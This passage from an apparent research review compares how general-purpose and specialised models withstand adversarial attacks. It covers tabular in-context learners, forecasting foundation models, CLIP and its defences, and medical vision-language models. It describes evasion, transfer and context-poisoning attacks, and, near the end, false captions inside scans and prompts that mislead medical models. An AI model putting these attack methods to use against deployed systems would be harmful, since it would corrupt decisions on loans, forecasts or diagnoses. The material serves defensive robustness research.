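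$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(h(x+\delta\mid C),\,y\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon$$

The altered row must also be one that could occur. A link's host name can't be longer than the whole link, and a loan applicant can't change the 19 columns that Lending Club controls. The attack combines gradient steps with a search that needs no gradients, so it can also be used on decision trees. The attacker has white-box access and, for the general-purpose models, also knows the context.

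Each cell in the table below gives accuracy before and after the attack. Djilani and colleagues measure accuracy only on rows in the class of interest, such as loans that went unpaid, so the second number is the share of these rows that the model still classifies correctly.

| Model | Loans (LCLD) | Web links (URL) | Patients (WIDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 (generalist) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
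| TabICL (generalist) | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| VIME | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| TabNet | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| RLN | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |

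Djilani and colleagues' conclusion that the generalists are "significantly more vulnerable than specialised models" holds for STG, a neural network that learns to ignore most columns, but not for specialised models as a group. Four of the seven specialised models did worse than both generalists on the loan and web-link data, and two did worse on the patient data.

XGBoost is probably the most relevant comparison, since many developers would otherwise use it. It roughly tied with the generalists on loans, did worse on web links and did somewhat better on patients, so replacing it with TabPFN seems to make little difference to evasion. A developer who chose by ordinary accuracy wouldn't have picked STG on any of the three datasets, but one willing to give up a few points of accuracy to resist evasion can do much better with a specialised model.

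Training on more data could explain part of STG's lead. The specialised models could train on as many as 915,000 loans, while the generalists' context held at most 10,000, and Schmidt and colleagues' theorem suggests that robust accuracy needs more examples than ordinary accuracy. But the whole URL training set fits in the context, and STG still led on URL by more than 30 points.

TabICL's accuracy on web links also depended on the type of attack. It was 82.9% with gradient steps alone and 20.2% when the search was added. A gradient attack can fail because the gradients are uninformative, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that the model is hard to fool.

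### Attacked examples in the context

Because these general-purpose models learn a task from the context, a developer can attempt adversarial training without changing the weights. Djilani and colleagues replaced context rows with attacked versions, kept the correct labels, and updated the attacked rows over up to 20 rounds. If TabPFN predicts by a vote among similar rows, this could work because a disguised bad loan would then resemble other disguised bad loans in the context, all labeled "unpaid".

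The table shows accuracy under the full attack. It adds a fourth dataset, HELOC, which contains homeowners' credit histories. The last row shows results for the best adversarially trained specialised model on each dataset.

| Model and defence | LCLD | URL | WIDS | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, no defence | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 | 0.3 |
| TabPFN, context attacked by gradient steps | 14.7 | 25.9 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
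| TabPFN, context attacked by the full attack | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 | 35.4 |
| TabICL, no defence | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 | 10.9 |
| TabICL, context attacked by gradient steps | 20.8 | 31.0 | 50.3 | 10.8 |
| TabICL, context attacked by the full attack | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 | 40.8 |
| Best specialised model, adversarially trained | 69.9 | 91.8 | 66.6 | 24.5 |

The gains from the full attack are large, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Standard adversarial training, which updates the weights, helped much less, raising TabPFN's score on loans only from 9.0% to 12.0%.

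The best specialised model still did best on three of the four datasets. The generalists did better on HELOC, possibly because they had a stronger form of training. The specialised models were trained with the standard procedure of Mądry and colleagues, which uses gradient steps. When the generalists' context also came from gradient steps, they scored 7.4% and 10.8%, compared with 24.5% for the specialised model.

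The scores after adversarial training can mislead because they cover only one class, so a model that predicts that class every time gets a perfect score. TabNet did this on HELOC and scored 100%, so the table omits it there. On loans it predicted the other class every time and scored zero. Djilani and colleagues give 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG on loans, but their later results table lists 13.4% under attack and only 16.7% on unaltered loans. The 69.9% in the table above is TabTransformer's score.

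### What an attacker can do with the context

Anyone can download TabPFN's weights, but a bank's context consists of its own customers' records. To test whether keeping the context secret helps, Djilani and colleagues built attacks with one context and used them on the same model with another. On loan data, TabPFN's accuracy was 9.2% when the attacker had the exact context, 32.6% with different loans from the same source, and 46.0% with only a tenth of the context. The three figures were much closer on patient data, at 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%.

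Secrecy is still a weak defence, because an attacker can build the attack on a different model. In an earlier version of the experiments, attacks built on VIME, one of the specialised neural networks, cut TabPFN's accuracy on loans to 5.5%, compared with 7.5% when TabPFN was attacked directly.

Attacks also transfer from generalist models to specialised ones, so the existence of generalists can harm a company that uses a specialised model. TabPFN is a convenient substitute for a model the attacker can't see, because it needs only some labelled rows and no training. In the same earlier experiments, attacks built on TabPFN cut XGBoost's accuracy on web links from 97.4% to 39.0%. The next best substitute, TabTransformer, cut it to 46.6%. On loans, TabPFN was a mediocre substitute, cutting XGBoost's accuracy to 33.4%, while VIME cut it to 10.2%, about as low as a direct attack did. Attacks built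 on TabPFN lowered STG's accuracy by less than eight points on every dataset.

An attacker who can alter the context can also exploit the way each generalist reaches its answer. Biloš and colleagues designed five such alterations, and all five lowered accuracy. One flips the labels of the few context rows that receive the most weight in TabPFN's vote. Another distorts the distances between rows, which TabICL's class averages depend on. These two affected the generalists differently from ordinary models refitted to the same altered data.

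Such tests don't measure evasion, because they apply a fixed rule to the data, whereas an evasion attacker changes one row at a time and searches for the change that works best. A model that handles noisy or distorted tables well may therefore fail against an optimised attack, and the reverse is also possible. Flipping labels also requires write access to the labelled examples. An attacker with that access could corrupt a specialised model's training data too, but the corruption would take effect only at the next retraining, while a generalist uses the altered context immediately.

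### Forecasting

Forecasting models predict the next values of a series, such as hourly electricity demand, from its recent past. An attacker might tamper with a sensor or intercept the readings on their way to the model. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six generalist forecasters on eight datasets, including traffic, weather, solar power, births and sales. None of the models had been trained on those datasets.

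The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to an input $x$ of $n$ past values, usually 128, to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sigma\, L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_0\le rn,\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon\,\mathrm{var}(x)$$

Under the first limit, the attacker can change at most a fraction $r$ of the values, and the second limits the size of each change. If the attacker wants a bad forecast, $\sigma$ is $+1$ and $y$ is the model's original forecast, so the attack pushes the new forecast away from the original. If the attacker wants a particular forecast, $\sigma$ is $-1$ and $y$ is that target.

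Zhang and colleagues report the increase in error as a multiple of the ordinary error, so 1 means that the error doubled. The ranges below run from the least to the most affected dataset, and each dataset's figure is an average over several limits on the attacker.

| Model | White-box gradient attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TabPFN-TS | not applicable | 0.52 to 2.50 |
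| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| Chronos | not applicable | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |

TimesFM, from Google, was among the most accurate forecasters on unaltered data and by far the most fragile. On solar power, TimesFM and Moirai had similar errors on unaltered data, but the white-box attack raised TimesFM's error almost 50-fold and roughly doubled Moirai's. TimesFM's accuracy therefore can't explain much of its fragility, although measuring the relative increase in error does make accurate models look more fragile.

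TimeMoE did worse under the black-box attack than the white-box one on every dataset. An attacker with full knowledge can also use the black-box method, so the white-box attack's weaker effect probably reflects unhelpful gradients, as with TabICL on web links. Chronos and TabPFN-TS, a version of TabPFN adapted for forecasting, convert values into discrete categories, so the gradient attack doesn't apply to them.

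UniTS held up best against the black-box attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training on several tasks and cite Mao and colleagues' work on vision networks. But UniTS differs from the other models in many other ways, and one robust model is weak evidence for that explanation.

Attackers could often choose the direction of the error too. With TimesFM, the white-box attack closed 58% of the gap between the original forecast and its mirror image, and about 80% of the gap to a forecast with a steady upward drift. Changing only a short stretch of the forecast was much harder, and the attempt left most models' forecasts further from the target than before. Altering the latest input values was usually most effective.

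It is hard to judge how small these changes to the input were, because the limit on each one scales with the variance, which is in squared units. For a series with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, $\epsilon=0.25$ allows changes of up to 25 megawatts, or two and a half standard deviations. If the same series were measured in gigawatts, the limit would allow almost no change. Comparisons between datasets are therefore unreliable, but models tested on the same dataset faced the same limits.

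Larger models and longer inputs are part of the appeal of general-purpose models, but both sometimes increased vulnerability to attack. Larger versions of a model were mostly more vulnerable to the gradient attack, although size made no consistent difference to the black-box one. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which makes size a necessary condition for smoothness without guaranteeing that larger models are smoother. Longer inputs made forecasts more accurate when there was no attack, but raising the length from 128 to 512 values increased the error under white-box attack more than sevenfold when the attacker could change half of the values. Part of that increase comes from the attacker having four times as many values to change.

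Zhang and colleagues did not run the attack on any specialised forecasters, so their results cannot show whether general-purpose models are easier to evade. They cite earlier attacks that succeeded against small, purpose-built forecasting models, but those attacks used different methods and data. Under the same attack, the general-purpose models ranged from almost unaffected to useless, and a forecaster trained on one dataset could fall anywhere in that range.

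## Is a zero-shot image classifier easier to fool than a fine-tuned one?

Researchers have run the same tests on zero-shot CLIP and on image classifiers trained for one task, a comparison that is missing for forecasting. Zero-shot CLIP keeps its accuracy better when only the style of the pictures changes, for example from photographs to sketches. When an attacker calculates the worst change to each pixel, both kinds of model fail almost completely unless their training included attacked pictures, and CLIP fails at smaller changes.

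### From a picture to a label

To use CLIP zero-shot, a developer writes each possible label into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". As in the sticky-note tests, CLIP picks the label whose vector $t_c$ best matches the picture's. In a pixel attack, the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the picture $x$ before it reaches the image encoder $f$:

$$s_c=\frac{f(x+\delta)\cdot t_c}{\lVert f(x+\delta)\rVert\,\lVert t_c\rVert},\qquad \hat{c}=\arg\max_c\, s_c$$

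The change moves the picture's vector but not the label vectors. To find it, the attacker maximises the classification error for the correct label $y$,

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(s_y/\tau)}{\sum_c\exp(s_c/\tau)}\qquad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how much small differences in $s_c$ matter. Most tests use a limit of $\epsilon=1/255$. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and this limit allows the attacker to raise or lower each value by one, which nobody would notice.

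Fine-tuned CLIP works in nearly the same way. As Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues explain in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), zero-shot CLIP's label vectors act as the weights of a classifier's last layer. Fine-tuning replaces them with weights learned from labelled pictures, and may change $f$ too. The same attack works on both versions.

### Sketches, paintings and unfamiliar scenes

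Wortsman and colleagues separate natural changes to pictures, such as a new style or source, from artificial ones, such as pixel attacks. They compared a large zero-shot CLIP model with a version whose last layer was fine-tuned on ImageNet's standard 1,000-label task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test pictures | Zero-shot CLIP | Fine-tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 |
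| New photographs, collected like ImageNet | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| Sketches | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Objects in varied scenes | 70.0 | 66.2 |
| Photographs that an older classifier got wrong | 77.2 | 75.3 |

Fine-tuning added 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on the new photographs that most resemble it. On the other four sets, accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average. (Some sets use fewer labels, so the rows aren't comparable with each other.)

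Classifiers trained only on ImageNet lose much more accuracy than CLIP models when the style of the images changes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using the same architectures. With ResNet-50, the ImageNet classifier scored 76% on ImageNet and 35% on renditions, while CLIP scored 60% and 61%. CLIP's advantage was narrower with a newer design, ViT-B/32. It was clearly more accurate on renditions and sketches but no better or worse on the other five natural test sets, partly because its ImageNet accuracy was lower to begin with.

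Some of CLIP's resilience may come from test pictures, or near copies of them, being in its web training data. Wang, Jia and colleagues removed test pictures that resembled images in a known part of that data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on the new ImageNet-like photographs and rose on a set of artificially restyled pictures. The drop is suggestive, but the removed photographs may also have been easier to classify.

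A developer can keep most of the benefit of both versions by averaging their weights. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_1$ for those after, Wortsman and colleagues use

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

and recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when the developer has no better information. A weight of 0.2 that fine-tuning raised to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The result is a single model that costs no more to run. Accuracy on the five altered sets rose by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.6 points. On six further tests, including satellite images from new regions and successive video frames, averaging gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and cost at most 0.3 points on the original task.

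Averaging the weights of two networks normally produces a network no better than an untrained one. It apparently works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and stays close enough to them that every point on the straight line between the two versions is accurate. When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, which helps because the two models tend to make different mistakes.

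### Attacks on pixels

Resilience to sketches doesn't protect a model against pixel attacks. Wang, Jia and colleagues attacked both ViT-B/32 models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with pixel changes limited to 8/255. The table shows the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly.

| Attack | Zero-shot CLIP | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 78.7 |
| White-box, one step | 10.2 | 22.0 |
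| White-box, repeated steps | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Black-box, using queries | 41.0 | 72.0 |
| Transfer from another ImageNet classifier | 62.8 | 77.0 |

Repeated white-box steps defeated both models. The difference was clearer under the black-box attack, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, where CLIP lost 22 points and the specialised model about 7. The repeated white-box steps also needed smaller changes to fool CLIP, with a median of about a quarter of one colour level, compared with one full level for the specialised model. That difference matters less in practice, because an ordinary image file stores only whole levels.

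The transfer attack, built on a larger ResNet trained on ImageNet, barely affected either ViT but did affect the ResNets. It cut the specialised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 56%, but CLIP's ResNet-50 fell only from 60% to 54%. CLIP's unusual training therefore gives some protection against attacks built on ordinary classifiers. An attacker who knows the target is CLIP can get around this protection by building the attack on CLIP itself, which is free to download.

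These specialised models differ from CLIP in their training data as well as their task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* by testing one CLIP model before and after ordinary fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on unaltered TinyImageNet pictures from 56.0% to 58.6%. A ten-step attack with a limit of 1/255 cut the accuracy of both versions to 0.39%. Across 16 datasets, zero-shot CLIP averaged 17.4% accuracy under this attack and the fine-tuned version 13.8%, so task fine-tuning alone gave no protection.

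The 17.4% figure overstates zero-shot CLIP's robustness. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, cut its accuracy to 1.7% at the same limit. A larger CLIP model doesn't help either. In tests for *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), CLIP-L/14 was more accurate than the smaller CLIP-B/32 on unaltered pictures, but both scored between 0.2% and 6.6% under attack on every group of datasets.

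### Training CLIP on attacked pictures

Adversarial fine-tuning continues CLIP's training on attacked pictures, with the aim of making the model resist attack even on tasks not included in that extra training. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, with a method now known as TeCoA. It applies the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues to CLIP's classification error $L$. The training changes only the image encoder's weights and leaves the text encoder frozen, so a developer can still supply new labels afterwards. Mao, Geng and colleagues report an average gain of more than 31 points in robust accuracy over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

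The table shows results from *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026). Dong, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with several methods and attacked it with 20 steps at a limit of 1/255. The last two columns are averages over the 14 datasets not used for fine-tuning.

| Method | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, unaltered | Other datasets, attacked |
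|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 59.1 | 1.5 | 65.3 | 7.6 |
| TeCoA (2022) | 58.7 | 41.5 | 52.2 | 38.7 |
| PMG-AFT (2024) | 60.2 | 38.9 | 57.2 | 39.8 |
| FARE (2024) | 57.9 | 29.8 | 59.8 | 38.5 |
| AoS (2025) | 60.6 | 47.3 | 61.8 | 43.6 |
| Dong and colleagues (2026) | 61.9 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 45.1 |

Much of the protection carries over to unfamiliar datasets. However, TeCoA lowers ordinary accuracy on those datasets by 13 points overall, compared with almost nothing on ImageNet. Accuracy in identifying car models fell from 52% to 27%, and in identifying food dishes from 84% to 47%. Later methods have recovered most of this loss.

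PMG-AFT, a method from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, adds two penalties to TeCoA's objective. The first grows when the new model's output for an attacked picture differs from the original CLIP's output for the same attacked picture. The second grows when the new model's outputs for attacked and unaltered pictures differ. In their experiments with fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, the penalties raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 32.0% on attacked pictures and from 47.0% to 55.7% on unaltered ones. But on TinyImageNet itself, TeCoA was more accurate under attack, at 19.3% compared with 14.8%.

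Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) dropped the labelled dataset in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. They attacked a million captioned pictures from the web and trained CLIP to match each attacked picture with its own caption, as in its original training. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the model's average accuracy over 14 unfamiliar datasets was 37.7%, compared with 32.2% for TeCoA and 0.05% for undefended CLIP. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also uses captions and reports gains over label-based methods of about 12 points at 2/255 and 6.5 at 4/255.

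Xing and colleagues also show that adversarial fine-tuning can damage resilience to natural changes, much as ordinary fine-tuning does. After PMG-AFT training on ImageNet, accuracy rose slightly on unaltered ImageNet pictures, from 59.8% to 61.7%. But it fell from 29.7% to 12.3% on the photographs chosen because an older classifier got them wrong, and from 33.3% to 21.5% on objects in varied scenes. Adversarial fine-tuning could therefore make the model worse for a developer who worries more about unusual photographs than about attackers.

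The protection is also limited to very small changes. Xing and colleagues' model, trained against changes of 1/255, scored 20.4% under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. Training against larger changes helps, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. When Dong and colleagues trained and tested at 4/255, their method averaged 14.7% under AutoAttack and only 38.8% on unaltered pictures.

Results differ between papers, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers. For FARE at 1/255, Xing and colleagues report an average accuracy of 21% under AutoAttack, while Dong and colleagues report 37% on largely the same datasets. TeCoA's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed in Dong and colleagues' tests, but *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports a fall from 67.4% to 52.4%.

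An option that takes less computation is to leave CLIP's weights alone and train a few extra vectors that enter the model along with the picture or the label. In *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024) trained vectors for both, and beat the previous best method of this type on ImageNet by 16.9 points of ordinary accuracy and 7.5 points of robust accuracy. But training so few values seems to limit the protection. A version of Dong and colleagues' method that trained only extra vectors averaged 32.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.7% when they trained the whole image encoder.

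### One list of labels or every possible list

A defence for a known task has less to protect. Suppose the picture's vector $v$ and all the label vectors have length 1. CLIP prefers the correct label $y$ to a wrong label $k$ by the margin $m_k=v\cdot(t_y-t_k)$. If an attack moves $v$ by $\Delta v$, the margin shrinks by at most $\lVert\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert t_y-t_k\rVert$, so the answer can't change as long as

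$$\lVert\Delta v\rVert\;<\;\min_{k\neq y}\;\frac{m_k}{\lVert t_y-t_k\rVert}.$$

With ten known labels, each image has nine wrong answers. Training only has to stop $v$ from moving far in nine directions, because movement in any other direction does no harm. A model may be able to tell horses from trucks and frogs under attack without having learned anything that stops an attacker from moving a horse image's $v$ towards "zebra". If users can supply any labels, almost any direction could matter, so it is safest to keep $\Delta v$ small in all of them.

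FARE trains a model against an attack that ignores labels and pushes the picture's vector as far as possible from where it started. The training then pulls the vector back. In Dong and colleagues' tests, FARE kept more accuracy on unaltered images from unfamiliar datasets than TeCoA did, but was 12 points less robust on ImageNet. An attacker can use the same label-free attack against a model whose label list is secret.

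Dong and colleagues found that a defence can fail when the labels change but the pictures don't. They took CLIP models defended on ImageNet's specific labels, such as "horse" and "zebra", and tested them on broader categories, such as "equine". TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE all had poor robust accuracy on the broader labels. Attacks built to change the broad category often changed the specific answer too. Dong and colleagues' method trains on several levels of category at once, which probably explains part of its lead.

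The label vectors add to the difficulty. *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025) describes work showing that CLIP places the vectors for different labels close together, leaving narrow margins between them. A developer with a fixed list of labels can spread those vectors apart or replace them, but doing this for every possible label risks losing the relationships between meanings that make zero-shot use possible.

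Results on CIFAR10, which has ten labels, give a rough idea of how much specialising can help. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained on that dataset alone in 2017, scored 46% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8. Xing and colleagues' defended CLIP scored 50% when the attacker could change each value by up to 1. The comparison is unfair to CLIP because it was tested with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attack used in 2017, and because it normally works on enlarged copies of these small pictures, which gives the attacker 49 times as many pixels to change. Still, the specialised network scored nearly as well against changes eight times as large, with far less pretraining.

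### CLIP against a robust specialised model

However, *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparison in which undefended CLIP resisted attack better than XCiT-L12, a specialised classifier from a public ranking of robust models. The paper describes the attack as FGSM, the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, but its results cover 80 steps. The table shows the probability each model gave to the correct label and to the attacker's target label.

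| Step | CLIP, correct | CLIP, attacker's | XCiT-L12, correct | XCiT-L12, attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 0.5% | 74.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 50.8% | 9.9% | 40.7% | 20.1% |
| 40 | 40.1% | 13.6% | 25.6% | 31.2% |
| 60 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 14.1% | 47.6% |
| 80 | 18.1% | 33.4% | 13.4% | 52.1% |

XCiT-L12 favoured the attacker's label by step 40 and CLIP by step 80, so the attack fooled both. CLIP took more steps, but it also began with a much lower probability for that label. The probability grew 64-fold in CLIP and only sevenfold in XCiT-L12, which could just as well suggest that CLIP's output was easier to change. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call these "quick experiments" and report neither a limit on the size of the change to the image nor robust accuracy over a set of pictures, so the result is too weak to support a ranking of the two models.

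Even a true one-step attack would be weak evidence. The gradient describes how the error changes close to the original picture, but one large step relies on the same direction remaining best all the way to the limit. If the error surface curves, that step can miss an adversarial example that several smaller steps would find. In tests by Wang, Jia and colleagues, a CLIP model scored 14.6% after one step and zero after repeated steps.

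Even a multi-step attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. Xing and colleagues tested TGA-ZSR, a defence designed to keep CLIP's attention on the right part of the picture. Its accuracy averaged 37.9% under a ten-step attack at 1/255, better than TeCoA or PMG-AFT, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that a company could protect CLIP by concealing its weights and gradients. But anyone can download CLIP's weights, and the black-box attack that cut its accuracy from 63% to 41% didn't use gradients.

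## Are medical models harder to attack than general ones?

Some medical tests give several general and specialised models the same questions under the same pressure, which the CLIP experiments mostly did not do. Medical models are the hardest to mislead in one test, the easiest in another and no different from general models in a third. The results differ partly because the tests apply very different kinds of pressure, from tiny pixel changes to a user who claims that a senior doctor disagrees.

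"Medical model" also has two meanings. Most of the specialists in these tests are general vision-language models that were trained further on medical images and writing. These models take a picture and a question and reply in text. MedGemma, for example, is a medical version of Google's general model Gemma that still accepts any question. Only a few tests include the other kind, a model fine-tuned on the exact type of question it will face.

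### Pixel attacks with full access

In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of specialist, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. They fine-tuned both from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general model from Alibaba, on about 71,000 questions from OmniMedVQA and kept about 17,700 for testing. OmniMedVQA is a multiple-choice collection covering eight kinds of medical image, including X-rays, CT scans and microscope slides. The attack used repeated gradient steps and changed only the image.

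| Model | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, general | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, general | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, medical | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned, direct answers | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned, with reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, adversarially trained, direct answers | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, adversarially trained, with reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

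Ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by 17 points on unaltered images but lowered them by 33 under attack. MedGemma lost about 14 points under attack, slightly less than the general models, so medical training itself doesn't seem to have made it vulnerable. Adversarial training on the task produced the most robust models in the test, as it did with CLIP.

The general models' scores look too high, though. Iterative white-box attacks cut CLIP's accuracy to zero, and I see no obvious reason why a chat model's image encoder should be so much harder to attack. Even the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell only to about 25%, roughly what guessing among four options would give, while a strong attack should push it well below that. Pramana and colleagues report the strength of the attack they trained against but not of the one they tested with. A stronger attack might shrink the gap between the general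 and fine-tuned models by bringing both close to zero.

The 84.5% may be just as optimistic. Pramana and colleagues tested the defended models only against the type of attack used in training, because they lacked the computing power to try other types or adaptive attacks. A stronger attack could undo much of that result, as it did for one CLIP defence.

### Attacks built on other models

An attacker who wants to fool a hospital's model will rarely have its weights. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) built their attack on four freely available CLIP models and used it against six other models. The attack changes patches of background by up to 16 colour levels to draw the model's attention there, and leaves the diagnostically important part of the image unchanged. In one example, the attack changed a model's report from a possible brain tumour to a normal scan.

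A language model judged how far each report on an attacked image departed from the report on the original. Ghosh and colleagues then multiplied this misdirection score by the similarity of the two images, so that visible tampering would count against the attack:

$$\text{combined score}=\text{misdirection}\times\text{image similarity}$$

For InternVL, that is about 0.79 × 0.85 = 0.67. The scores below are therefore not attack success rates, but a lower score still means a more resistant model.

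| Model | Kind | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | general | 0.672 |
| QwenVL-7B | general | 0.629 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | medical | 0.570 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general, with reasoning | 0.408 |
| GPT-5 | general, with reasoning | 0.408 |
| MedVLM-R1 | medical, with reasoning | 0.340 |

Specialisation explains little of this. MedVLM-R1 was the most resistant model, but BioMedLlama-Vision was closer to the open general models than to MedVLM-R1. BioMedLlama-Vision's score also varied widely by image type. It was the most vulnerable of the six models on MRI scans, at 0.79, and the least vulnerable on mammograms, at 0.24.

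Ghosh and colleagues credit reasoning, and the order of the table fits that explanation. However, they didn't test any model with reasoning switched on and off, and the three reasoning models differ from the others in size, maker and training data. Pramana and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by training versions of one model with and without reasoning. The reasoning version did two points better after adversarial training and one point worse after ordinary fine-tuning. Any protection reasoning gave against pixel attacks in that test was small.

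The third explanation is that MedVLM-R1 may differ more than general models do from the models used to build the attack. Transfer attacks tend to work best on models similar to the ones they were built on. Many open general models have image encoders that resemble CLIP, though the encoder designs of Gemini and GPT-5 are not public. If this explanation is right, building the attack on a medical image encoder should raise MedVLM-R1's score. Without that experiment, we can't tell whether this difference or reasoning explains the score of 0.340, which shows only that MedVLM-R1 resists attacks built on CLIP.

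### Poor-quality images

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) degraded medical images in 40 ways, such as blur, noise, compression and the streaks that metal implants leave on CT scans. These changes were not optimised as attacks, so the results show how reliable the models are on degraded images but give little evidence of how they would perform against a skilled attacker.

On 500 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy with clean images, at 67%, but lost 36 points, or 54% of its score, with degraded ones. The three medical models each lost less than 20% of their scores, and MedGemma lost only 3.1 points. But GPT-4o-mini, the only other general model, lost only 12% of its score. The large gap therefore comes from Gemini alone, and may have a cause unrelated to its being a general model.

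MedGemma was much less reliable after it was fine-tuned for a harder task, which was to draw a box around the part of the image that a question refers to. Its accuracy fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on degraded ones. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to the fine-tuning, but drawing a box also requires finer visual detail than choosing from a list. The general models, which had no fine-tuning, scored between 0% and 10% on clean images, too low for a useful comparison.

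Their tests of models that outline organs and tumours give better evidence about fine-tuning, because the task stayed the same and only the training method changed. Updating all the weights gave the most robust models, whose scores fell by an average of 0.025 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the outline matches the correct one. Scores fell by 0.048 with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. Pramana and colleagues also used LoRA, which may explain some of the fragility they found, although their adversarially trained models used it too and resisted attacks well.

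### False captions on the scan

Like CLIP, medical vision-language models can be misled by written words. In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) put false information in three places: a caption inside the image, a caption in the text prompt, and a suggested answer in the prompt. Their Aloe-Vision models are medical versions of the general Qwen2-VL models, so the first four rows of this table show two models before and after medical training. The figures are percent accuracy in classifying medical images.

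| Model | No attack | False caption in image | False caption in prompt | Wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, general | 51.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| Aloe-Vision-7B, medical | 59.6 | 2.3 | 15.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, general | 59.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 35.6 |
| Aloe-Vision-72B, medical | 63.0 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 75.0 |
| Lingshu-7B, medical | 78.8 | 1.2 | 18.8 | 45.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B, medical | 59.1 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 14.9 |
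| GPT-5.2, general | 70.2 | 6.4 | 10.9 | 38.5 |

Medical and general models both scored worse than guessing when a caption inside the image gave a wrong answer. Guessing would score about 42%, so a model that scores 1% is almost always repeating the caption's answer, not just getting confused by it. HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B scored highest, at 22.7%, about half the score of guessing.

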